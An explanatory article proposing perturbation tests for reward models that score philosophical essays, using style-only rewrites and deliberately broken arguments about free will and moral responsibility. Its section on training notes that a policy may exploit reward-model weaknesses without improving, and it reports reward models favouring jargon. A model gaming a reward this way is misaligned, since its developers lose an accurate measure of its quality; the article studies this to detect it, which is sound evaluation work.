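# Testing philosophical reward models by changing style and breaking arguments

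## What a reward model for philosophy is, and how it can be tested without an answer key

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a text a numerical score. AI developers use the scores to train a second model, the policy, to write texts that score higher, a method that became widely known through ChatGPT. Most reward models score qualities of a chatbot's answers, such as helpfulness. A reward model for philosophy would score essays and arguments about free will, ethics or consciousness. Philosophical questions have no answer key, so nobody can check the scores against the right answers.

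Two tests partly avoid that difficulty. The tester either changes a text's style while keeping its argument or breaks the argument while keeping the style, then measures how the score changes. Researchers in several fields have published parts of these tests, but no published study seems to have run the full set on a reward model for philosophy, so combining them for that purpose is a proposal.

### From comparisons to a score

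Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they have the language model generate new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Comparisons are popular because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

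The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of texts A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose essay A scores 2.0 and essay B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, which means the reward model predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and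 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty.

This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73 percent, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. A perturbation test changes one feature of a text and measures how the score changes, so it needs only the difference between two versions written for the same prompt. The tester doesn't have to decide what counts as a high score in philosophy.

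Some annotators give ratings instead, say from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, developers mostly reduce these to a winner and a loser, though Llama 2's training also used the size of the gap, which Llama 3's developers dropped after seeing diminishing returns. A cheaper option is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare texts, which can serve as the reward model. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that tells such judges to ignore the answers' length and order, an instruction that would be unnecessary if length and order reliably had no effect on their judgments.

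Small flaws in the reward model become serious in the last step, because training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model without getting any better. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The penalty slows the drift but does not correct the score.

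The score is only as good as the judgements behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the learned reward as a stand-in for whatever aspects of a text the annotators relied on. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that annotators may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong. In arithmetic, a developer can catch such mistakes by checking the sums.

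### Why philosophy has no answer key

An answer key is an independent record of the correct answers that could be used to check the scores. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) pairs arguments with expert ratings. It classes most philosophical issues as questions with no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling them.

Expert opinion falls far short of an answer key, as the debate over free will shows. Determinism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* roughly defines it, is the claim that facts about the past, together with the laws of nature, determine everything that happens, including everything anyone chooses. Compatibilists think free will could exist even if determinism is true. In the 2020 survey results on PhilPapers' *Free will* page, 59 percent of 1,758 respondents accepted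 or leaned towards compatibilism. Another 19 percent favoured libertarianism (people have free will, and determinism is false), and 11 percent favoured the view that there is no free will. Opinion can also change when the right answer presumably hasn't. In the survey's comparison over time, which counts a different set of respondents, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1 percent in 2009 to 62.8 percent in 2020.

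In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other fields that rest on argument. A forecaster's long-range predictions are hard to grade today, but the short-range ones can be graded. Philosophers, and ethicists especially, never get such feedback. They can see where a consensus forms, but that consensus may be wrong.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, wants AIs to be good at philosophy. He argues that advanced AIs will have to extend human concepts to situations that no human has faced. Manipulation is his main example. An AI that can predict how a person will react to every possible phrasing has to work out which ways of talking to that person are manipulative. It cannot always ask the person, because its phrasing of the question may determine the answer. He therefore calls for ways of evaluating philosophical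 reasoning that match the best human evaluators and eventually surpass them. A reward model is one obvious way to use such evaluations in training.

His target is the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and he leaves open whether ethics has any objectively correct method beyond that. On his view, human standards are part of the target, which complicates the complaint that a reward model merely copies human taste. But annotators supply what philosophers happen to admire this decade, which can differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

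### Fashion in wording and fashion in doctrine

Fashion-tracking means scoring philosophy by what the profession currently admires rather than by its merit. A reward model can track fashion in wording, giving a text points for sounding like good current philosophy, such as through its vocabulary or tone. It can also track fashion in doctrine, giving a text points for supporting a popular view. For example, a reward model whose annotators were mostly compatibilists might score a mediocre defence of compatibilism above a better attack on it, even if both authors wrote plainly.

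A reward model's bias toward a doctrine is much harder to diagnose than a bias toward a style. Compatibilist essays, for example, may score higher because compatibilists have better arguments. But using "moreover" instead of "also" doesn't make an argument better, so a higher score for that choice would indicate bias.

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, training a model on a reward changed its wording without changing its doctrine. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoped that a model rewarded for arguing well would also judge well. They extracted 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and had a small language model argue each one from five ethical standpoints, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. The model wrote eight answers per prompt and then judged every pair of them in both orders. Its overall preferences became the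 reward. Before training, the model seemed to be a reasonably good judge. It gave a stable verdict on about two-thirds of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, and 78.5 percent of those verdicts matched human preference.

After training, the policy used "must" and "should" more often, wrote shorter sentences, and used "because" less and "thus" more. Reversing the order of the options on hard moral questions changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3 percent. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent, and it accepted a user's slanted framing of a problem slightly more often. The researchers wrote that the policy had acquired "a register, not an ethical doctrine". The stylistic changes were largely the same under all five ethical theories, with 86 percent of the features moving in the same direction under every one. Kantian vocabulary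 became rarer even in answers to Kantian prompts.

The experiment used one small model that graded itself. No human assessed the arguments it wrote, and no one showed that professional philosophers admire its new style. The experiment does show that a judge's ratings can match people's fairly well on human-written arguments, yet still reward a style of writing once a policy trains against them.

### Testing a program when nobody knows the right output

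Software testers have dealt with missing answer keys for decades. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) discusses a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, a tester cannot easily check whether the program's path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. The tester can also pick a point along the reported path and check that the shortest distances from x to that point and from there to y add up to the original total. In the paper's example, a faulty program returns a plausible distance of 34, and further runs like these expose the fault.

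Chen and colleagues called this metamorphic testing. The tester chooses a relation that should hold between outputs, with a suspected fault in mind, and checks whether it does. If it doesn't, at least one output is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Outputs can still be wrong when the relation holds, since a program that returned zero for every pair of points would pass both checks.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to models that process language, with a method and tool called CheckList. Two of its test types need no correct labels, because they check only how the output changes. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Ribeiro and colleagues ran both on commercial software that rates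 how positive a text is, using tweets to airlines. When they swapped one place name for another, Google's system changed its prediction in 20.8 percent of cases. When they added negative phrases such as "You are lame.", its rating became noticeably more positive in 34.6 percent of cases.

Both kinds of test can also be used in philosophy. The last two rows of the table describe the proposal, and the other rows come from the published work.

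| What the tester examines | Change to the input | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path program | Swap the two ends | Same distance |
| Sentiment model, invariance test | Swap one place name for another | Same sentiment |
| Sentiment model, directional test | Add an insult | Sentiment no more positive |
| Reward model for philosophy, invariance test | Change the style; keep every premise, inference and conclusion | Same score |
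| Reward model for philosophy, directional test | Break an inference; keep the style | Lower score |

Both the style test and the logic test are needed, for the same reason that the shortest-path checks were not enough. A reward model that gave every text a score of 5 would pass the style test but fail the logic test.

"Same score" should allow for small differences, since scores vary for trivial reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues ignored changes below a fixed threshold in their directional tests. For a reward model, a tester can measure this variation with control edits, which are similar in size to the test edits but should leave the score unchanged. A style-only rewrite changes the wording, tone or presentation but not the argument. It must also stay readable, because a less clear text may deserve a lower score.

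### An argument to test with

The tests need an argument whose logic is easy to inspect and whose conclusion is controversial. This one, worded for illustration, is a close relative of the Classical Incompatibilist Argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004):

- (P1) People could have acted otherwise if and only if determinism is false.
- (P2) No one is morally responsible unless they could have acted otherwise.
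- (K) So if determinism is true, no one is morally responsible.

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. This one is valid when P1 is read as a claim about each person. K follows because, if determinism is true, then by P1 no one could have acted otherwise, and so by P2 no one is morally responsible.

A search for counterexamples gives the same result. K is false only if determinism is true and somebody is morally responsible. P2 then implies that this person could have acted otherwise, which P1 rules out. So no possible situation makes both premises true and K false.

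The proof uses only half of P1, the claim that people could not have acted otherwise if determinism is true. The proof doesn't need the other half, that people could have acted otherwise if determinism is false, and that half is easy to doubt. A random event inside a distant star would make determinism false without giving anyone on Earth an extra option. Someone who rejects P1 for this reason should call the argument unsound, because a sound argument must be valid and have true premises. The argument would still be valid, and K might still be true.

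Philosophers have attacked both premises. Classical compatibilists held that a person "could have acted otherwise" if she would have done so had she wanted to, which can be true in a deterministic world. The Encyclopedia's counterexample is Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but picking it up was never open to her. Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle behind P2 in 1969, arguing that people can be responsible for what they do even when they have no alternative.

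None of these disputes is about whether K follows from P1 and P2. A compatibilist who thinks K is false and a free will sceptic who thinks it is true can agree that K follows from the premises. A tester with no opinion on free will can therefore write an equally polished second version in which K no longer follows, and know that its reasoning is worse. Both versions conclude K, so any points the reward model adds or subtracts for the popularity of that conclusion should affect both scores about equally and mostly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

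## Making a rewrite that changes one feature of style

A style test needs two versions of an essay that make the same argument and differ in one feature of style. To measure how many points a reward model adds for technical vocabulary, for example, a tester can compare a version that uses terms such as "incompatibilism" with one that uses plainer words.

### Why comparing existing essays misleads

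Comparing a reward model's average scores for jargon-heavy and plain essays doesn't isolate the effect of jargon, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Jargon-heavy essays come mostly from professional philosophers, whose work referees and copy-editors have already improved, while many plain ones come from students. The gap between the averages would therefore include the effects of better arguments, fewer typos and tidier formatting, and it could be large even if jargon had no effect on the scores.

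Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that, for a simplified panel of LLM judges, even unlimited scores may not be enough to tell quality from style. Each judge's score is a weighted sum of a text's quality and one stylistic feature. If the two vary independently with the same bell-shaped distribution, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same pattern of scores. Shin and Sala propose changing the style, trying to keep the content, and having the same judges score the text again.

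### Why a single rewrite is not enough

A tester could ask a language model to rewrite each essay with more jargon and change nothing else. Models tend to be better at adding the jargon than at leaving everything else alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they had asked it to change. If a rewrite adds jargon to an essay and also corrects its typos, the change in score combines the effects of both.

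A rewrite meant to change only the style sometimes changes the argument as well. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for such cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Told to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku kept the conclusion but changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which counts against the conclusion. The researchers also mapped the essays with a program that places texts of similar meaning close together. The models' revisions moved the essays further on this map than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. The models had seen an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged bigger changes than a request only to add jargon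 would.

### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) deals with side effects of rewriting, such as clean spelling, by comparing two texts that both have them. The language model rewrites the essay to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. The tester ignores the original's score and compares the scores of the two rewrites.

Write r(y) for the score of text y, Re(y, 1) for the model's rewrite of y with jargon, and Re(y, 0) for its rewrite without. For an essay that starts out plain, the estimated effect of jargon is

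d = r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and for an essay that starts out with jargon it is

d = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

Both formulas subtract the score of a rewrite without jargon from the score of a rewrite with it. The average of d over all the essays estimates the reward model's style sensitivity to jargon, which is the average change in score that jargon causes. A tester can also average d separately for the essays that originally had jargon and those that didn't. Reber and colleagues recommend thinking about which average matters, because adding a feature to texts that lack it may have a different effect from removing it from texts that have it.

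To illustrate the correction, suppose a reward model gives an argument 3.0 points, adds 0.5 for jargon and subtracts 0.8 for typos. Two essays make this argument, one in plain language and one with jargon, and both contain typos. The language model fixes the typos whenever it rewrites an essay.

| Original essay | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two rewrites |
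|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, typos | 2.2 | 3.5 (jargon) | 3.0 (plain) | 3.5 − 2.2 = +1.3 | 3.5 − 3.0 = +0.5 |
| Jargon, typos | 2.7 | 3.0 (plain) | 3.5 (jargon) | 2.7 − 3.0 = −0.3 | 3.5 − 3.0 = +0.5 |

The true effect of jargon is 0.5. A single rewrite makes jargon look far too valuable in the plain essay and harmful in the other. The two errors cancel when averaged only because both essays were equally messy. They would not cancel in a real collection, where the students' plain essays contain most of the typos.

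Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite works under two assumptions:

- **Direction.** The model's unrequested changes follow the same probability distribution whether it is adding the feature or removing it.
- **Additivity.** The score is a sum A + B. A depends on the feature and on whatever rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic. B depends on whatever rewriting may disturb, such as spelling. Clean spelling must therefore earn as many points in a jargon-heavy essay as in a plain one.

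A rewrite with jargon scores A(jargon) + B, and a rewrite without it scores A(plain) + B′. B and B′ may differ for any one essay, but the direction assumption gives them the same average, so the average difference between the two scores is A(jargon) − A(plain). By additivity, jargon would have made the same difference to the original essay's score, even with its typos. If scores are bounded and the tester samples texts independently from a population that contains both kinds, the estimate is right on average. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of texts, so using four times as many texts halves the error.

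These conditions are sufficient for the method to work, and Reber and colleagues offer them only to prove that it can work. Experiments are needed to test whether the conditions hold for a given feature.

### Experiments on film reviews and chatbot answers

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30 percent of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, but comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate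 and the simple comparison of average scores both moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In another experiment they replaced the reward model with a classifier that rates how positive a review is, and measured the effect of length. They selected about 9,000 reviews at a time, starting with equal shares of long and short reviews among the positive ones and ending with only long ones. The comparison of averages changed sharply with the selection. The single-rewrite estimate was much steadier, though it drifted below zero, and RATE's barely moved. They found the same pattern when they measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of 5,148 chatbot answers while varying how often helpful answers were also complex. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, with the double rewrite a little steadier. So most of the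 improvement can come from the first rewrite, and the second matters most when the rewriting model's side effects are large and fall mainly on one group.

The correction also changed the results for reward models that developers use, where comparing averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Does the direction of a rewrite matter in philosophy?

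Typos are an easy case, because a language model can add or remove them. Some published evidence suggests that other features are harder to remove cleanly than to add. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini add a feature to chatbot answers or remove one, then asked two LLM judges to rate the edits from 1 to 10, favoring those that changed the feature and little else. With simple instructions, additions averaged 9.38 and removals 7.97 according to one judge, and 9.44 and 8.43 according to the other. The gap shrank to about 0.3 points when the researchers first checked that the feature was relevant and pointed the rewriter to the right passage. They used only 50 pairs of answers, and one judge was the same model that had written the edits.

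Removing philosophical jargon from an essay can accidentally weaken its argument. A rewriter adding jargon can replace "the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens" with "determinism" without changing the meaning. But a rewriter removing jargon may turn "determinism" into "everything has a cause", which is a weaker claim because a cause might only make its effect likely. If the argument depends on determinism, it now has a gap. A good reward model should then lower the score, and the tester would mistake the drop for a bias against plain words.

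The size of the mistake depends on where the essay started. If the invented reward model subtracts 0.4 for the lost distinction, the plain essay scores 3.5 after the first rewrite and 2.6 after the second, so the estimated effect of jargon is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The jargon-heavy essay loses the distinction in its first rewrite and scores 2.6. If the second rewrite turns "everything has a cause" into "universal causation", the distinction is still missing, the score is 3.1, and the estimate is the correct 0.5. But if the rewriting model recognises a familiar debate and restores "determinism", the score is 3.5 and the estimate is 0.9 again. Errors of this kind make a reward model appear to favour jargon more than it does. A tester who ignored them could wrongly conclude that a careful reward model was tracking fashion.

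Additivity is doubtful too. A reward model might penalise typos more heavily in an essay full of technical terms, where they suggest that the writer doesn't understand the subject. RATE would then measure the effect of jargon in machine-polished prose, which could differ from its effect in rougher essays.

A tester can check part of this by copying the vowel experiment, adding typos only to the jargon-heavy essays and seeing whether the estimate stays the same. If it does, that would show that spelling corrections cancel out, but somebody would still have to look at the arguments to check whether lost distinctions do.

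The feature must also make sense for the text. GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes in a positive tone and then a negative one, and ended up with a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Some philosophical passages may likewise have no natural version without jargon, and the tester should leave them out. GPT-4o also tended to answer questions instead of rewriting them until Reber and colleagues told it not to. The same could happen with philosophical texts, which often contain questions.

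### Checking that the argument survived

A style rewrite should be checked for changes to the argument, because one altered word can break a short argument. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked models to edit documents from 52 professional fields and then undo the edit. After one round trip, the three best models recovered between 94 and 97 percent of the content. Those edits, such as splitting a ledger into files, could be reversed exactly, unlike an instruction such as "use less jargon".

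Simple automatic checks miss such words. Shin and Sala accepted a model's rewrite only if it kept every number and the same count of negations, added no web addresses, shared enough words with the original and had a similar length. They warn that these checks don't guarantee that a rewrite preserves the content. For example, the argument that determinism rules out moral responsibility has the premise "People could have acted otherwise if and only if determinism is false". If a rewrite drops "and only if", the conclusion no longer follows, but the numbers, negations and main words stay the same and the length barely changes. Counting negations would also have missed Claude Haiku's reversal, since both versions of that sentence contain "not" twice. But a faithful translation out of jargon could fail the word-overlap check because it replaces so many words.

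Better checks need people. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. For each version of the essay, a different person lists the premises, the conclusion and the steps between them, marking any premise that the text leaves unstated. Nobody sees more than one version.
2. Readers who know neither the purpose of the test nor which version came first compare the lists. They note any claim or step that is missing, new, or stronger or weaker than its counterpart.
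3. The tester discards the essay if either rewrite fails.
4. The tester reports the discard rate, separately for rewrites that add the feature and rewrites that remove it.

The readers must know enough philosophy to see that "determinism" and a plain definition of it mean the same thing. They will probably notice that some lists contain more jargon, but they don't need to know that the tester is measuring its effect. The tester should also slip in some deliberately damaged versions, such as one without "and only if", to learn how much of the damage the readers notice.

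Research on scientific claims gives some idea of how often a rewrite is likely to change the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four researchers judged 282 claims that a language model had reworded under instructions to preserve the meaning. They found 81.8 percent consistent with the original, including 90.0 percent of those where the model had inserted a single decorative word and 74.5 percent of those it had reworded to impress reviewers. If each statement in a three-statement argument independently had an 81.8 percent chance of keeping its meaning, all three would keep it only about 55 percent of the time.

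The researchers often disagreed about which claims had changed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.25. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much more common than the other, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.71. Wu and colleagues conclude that the researchers agreed that changes were uncommon but disagreed about what counted as one. A tester could therefore discard an essay if any reader objects, then repeat the analysis with a majority rule to see whether the stricter rule affects the results.

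Discard rates also provide evidence about the direction assumption. If readers reject 30 percent of the rewrites that remove jargon and 10 percent of those that add it, the errors they caught clearly depend on direction, and some of those they missed probably do too. Discarding rewrites also tends to leave essays whose arguments depend least on jargon, so the result may not apply to arguments that need it.

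### Automatic reconstruction of arguments

Listing premises by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of it. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called GAAR. A language model first looks for fallacies, then lists the conclusion and the premises, including unstated ones, and translates them into formal logic. A separate program, a logical solver, tests whether the conclusion follows and removes premises the proof doesn't use. The language model then translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If the list fails either test, the system tries again.

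In one example, GAAR reconstructed an argument that a society that allows contraception should also allow abortion, because both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first reconstruction was valid but relied on a premise about any two practices that prevent such development. The judging step rejected it because the premise would also apply to celibacy, which the original argument was not meant to cover. The second reconstruction compared only contraception and abortion, and it passed.

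With simple prompting, between 39 and 81 percent of the models' reconstructions were valid, compared with 100 percent with GAAR. A human expert found 207 of 209 translations into logic correct. Faithfulness to the text is harder to check. The automatic judge and a human expert agreed on which of two reconstructions was more faithful 89.5 percent of the time when neither called a tie, with a kappa of 0.54. Choosing the better of two reconstructions is also easier than noticing that one premise has become slightly weaker.

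The perfect validity figure is a reason for caution when checking rewrites. Unless GAAR detects a formal fallacy, it supplies whatever unstated premises the argument needs. This is often right, since about 41 percent of the premises in the team's dataset were unstated. But if a rewrite accidentally deletes a premise, GAAR may put it back, and the premise lists for the two versions will match. The comparison should therefore count a premise as changed if it was stated in one version and supplied by GAAR in the other.

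A test on philosophical material gave weaker results. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, used a model to extract arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia articles on ethical theories, and about a third of the arguments failed expert review. They then gave twelve models either the premises or the conclusion of each remaining argument and asked for the missing part. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and superfluous claims. The format of the answers explained part of the low scores, and five newer models reached 0.65 to 0.68 with the instructions that worked best for each. No human took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be, and the LLM judge agreed only moderately with a human.

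Telling the models how many premises to find raised their scores more than any other change. A content check can't give them that number, because the rewrite may have changed it. Kierans and colleagues also found that when they asked the models for a conclusion, removing the source text barely lowered scores and often raised them. The models had apparently already learned the standard arguments. A model like this may list a famous argument's original premises even when it is given a damaged version. A tester can check for this by giving the model the determinism argument without "and only if" and seeing whether the model puts those words back. Using obscure or newly written arguments reduces the risk. Even then, the models are better suited to drafting the lists than to deciding whether two lists match.

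## Adding jargon and citations

Technical terms and citations are common in professional philosophy, so a reward model that rewards fashionable wording might well favour them. Both are hard to test because they can also add content. "Determinism" may only abbreviate a longer phrase, but a citation may give the reader a reason to believe a premise.

### The same argument in plain and technical words

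Here is the argument about determinism and responsibility in two wordings, both composed for illustration.

| | Plain | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | People could have acted otherwise if, and only if, the past and the laws of nature do not together settle everything that happens. | Human agents have alternative possibilities if and only if determinism is false. |
| P2 | No one is morally responsible unless they could have acted otherwise. | Alternative possibilities are a necessary condition of moral responsibility. |
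| K | So if the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, no one is morally responsible. | So if determinism is true, no human agent is morally responsible. |

K follows in both columns by the same proof. A writer could sound still more professional by using P2's usual name, the principle of alternate possibilities. The name comes from Frankfurt, who argued against the principle in 1969 with cases like this one. Black wants Jones to do something and can force him to, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible for what he did.

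"By the principle of alternate possibilities, no one is morally responsible unless they could have acted otherwise" adds a name to P2 without changing its claim. But the name may remind informed readers of Frankfurt's case and make them expect a reply. If a reward model then lowers the score, the reason may be the missing reply rather than the jargon. Frankfurt's case is as strong an objection to P2 without the name, so a judge that already had the case in mind would have no reason to change the score.

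A tester could separate the two explanations with a third version that uses a newly coined name, such as "the options requirement", with no literature behind it. If the coined name changes the score as much as the established one does, the reward model is probably responding just to the presence of a name. Any extra effect of the established name probably comes from what the model has learned about that debate.

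A name harms an argument more when it replaces the premise, as in "Given the principle of alternate possibilities, determinism rules out moral responsibility." Readers who don't know the principle can't check the argument, so a lower score would be fair.

### Which terms a tester may swap

Suppose a rewrite replaces every sentence with one that is true in exactly the same possible situations. The old and new arguments then have the same counterexamples, so a valid argument stays valid. True premises also stay true, so a sound argument stays sound.

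Replacing ordinary phrases with jargon is difficult because philosophers disagree about which phrases mean the same thing. Many think that having free will requires being able to act otherwise, but some compatibilists deny this. A rewriter who replaces "could have acted otherwise" with "had free will" has therefore taken a side. To avoid this, the rewriter needs a definition that both sides accept.

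The jargon must also be consistent. If P1 mentions "alternative possibilities" and P2 mentions "the ability to do otherwise", the argument may still be valid, but the reader has to work out that the two phrases mean the same thing before seeing that K follows.

These points lead to a proposed rule. In a style-only rewrite, a tester may swap a technical term and a plain phrase if:

1. people on both sides of the dispute accept the phrase as a definition of the term;
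2. the rewriter makes the same swap everywhere in the argument;
3. the text still states every premise that it stated before, instead of only naming it.

| Swap | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "determinism" and "the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens" | Yes | Both sides can accept the definition |
| "X is a necessary condition of Y" and "no Y unless X" | Yes | The logical relation is the same |
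| "could have acted otherwise" and "had free will" | No | The definition is in dispute |
| "morally responsible" and "blameworthy" | No | People can be responsible for good actions |
| K and "incompatibilism is true" | No | Incompatibilism is a stronger claim |

The last swap is the easiest to miss. K is false only if determinism is true and somebody is morally responsible, so K is true if determinism happens to be false. Incompatibilism about responsibility is the stronger claim that determinism and moral responsibility can't occur together in any possible situation. P1 and P2 establish this only if they are meant to hold in every possible situation. An essay that ends "so incompatibilism is true" may therefore be invalid even though the plain version was valid, and a good reward model should lower its score.

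The tester should also tell the reward model who the readers are. Readers of a philosophy journal know what determinism is, but newspaper readers may not, and the technical version is worse for them.

### What reward models do with jargon

The closest published measurements come from general chatbot questions, not philosophy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three LLM judges on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used RATE's double rewrite to make one version of each answer with the feature and one without. Three people compared each pair, and the majority's choice was treated as the human preference.

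They report two measures. For each pair, let m be 1 if the model prefers the version with the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be the same for the human majority. Then

skew = average of m

miscalibration = average of |m − h|

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with the feature. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. Suppose the model prefers the version with jargon in five pairs out of ten, a skew of 50 percent, and the human majority prefers it in two. If both of those pairs are among the model's five, the model and the majority disagree on three pairs, and miscalibration is 30 percent. If neither is, they disagree on seven pairs, and miscalibration is 70 percent, with the same skew.

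The reward models preferred the jargon version 47.5 percent of the time, and people preferred it 20.9 percent of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half the cases for both jargon and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Given the percentages above, the reward models and people would disagree on jargon about 49 percent of the time if their choices were unrelated, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting when people would prefer jargon. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human choices, since the agreement figures imply that all three people agreed on only about a third of the jargon pairs that had a clear majority. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

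Whether a skew of 47.5 percent is a fault depends on the standard. Judged by human preferences, the reward models favored jargon far too often. But in the style test, both versions should get the same score, and small random differences would lead an unbiased model to favor each version about half the time. By that standard, the average skew looks nearly perfect. Human preference is a reasonable standard for a chatbot, whose users have to understand the answers. It is less clearly right for philosophy, where professional readers may find "determinism" easier to read than its definition.

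Skew also ignores the size of the differences. A reward model that adds 1.0 point for jargon in four essays and subtracts 0.1 in six has a skew of 40 percent, which suggests a mild dislike of jargon, but its style sensitivity is +0.34. A tester should report both numbers.

Some of Bharadwaj and colleagues' jargon rewrites would break the rule for swapping terms. They asked GPT-4o for terminology that would suit technically proficient readers, then for plain language that non-experts could easily follow. When they asked it to change length, they told it to change nothing else, but they did not do so for jargon. In their sample pair, the plain sentence says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The technical one adds that exercise promotes "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of stored fat, which is a claim about how exercise works. Some of the preferences may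 therefore have been about content.

Jargon did much better in the reward models' training data than in the rewrites. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. This may be because jargon in the training data often came with other qualities, such as expertise, which the rewrites held more nearly constant. A reward model trained on such data could learn to reward the jargon itself. Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. Retraining the reward models on pairs in which the version with jargon was rejected reduced their preference for jargon.

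Rhetorical devices can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants judge debates about detective stories. Four devices, including jargon, together shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, though no single device had a significant effect alone.

### Four versions of a citation

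A proposed citation test uses four versions of the essay that differ only in what follows P2:

- **No citation.**
- **A relevant, real work.** David Widerker's 1995 article in *The Philosophical Review* defends the principle of alternate possibilities against Frankfurt.
- **An irrelevant, real work.** This could be an article on perception from the same journal and about the same year.
- **An invented work.** The author and title are plausible, but the article does not exist.

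The citations have similar journals, dates and formats, so differences in these can't explain the results. No version describes what the cited work argues, because that would add content to the essay.

The score with an irrelevant citation minus the score with no citation gives the effect of having any citation. The score with a relevant citation minus the score with an irrelevant one gives the credit for relevance. If all three citations raise the score by the same amount, the reward model is rewarding the appearance of scholarship. A control edit of similar length, such as a harmless remark in brackets, would show how much the score changes when any text is added.

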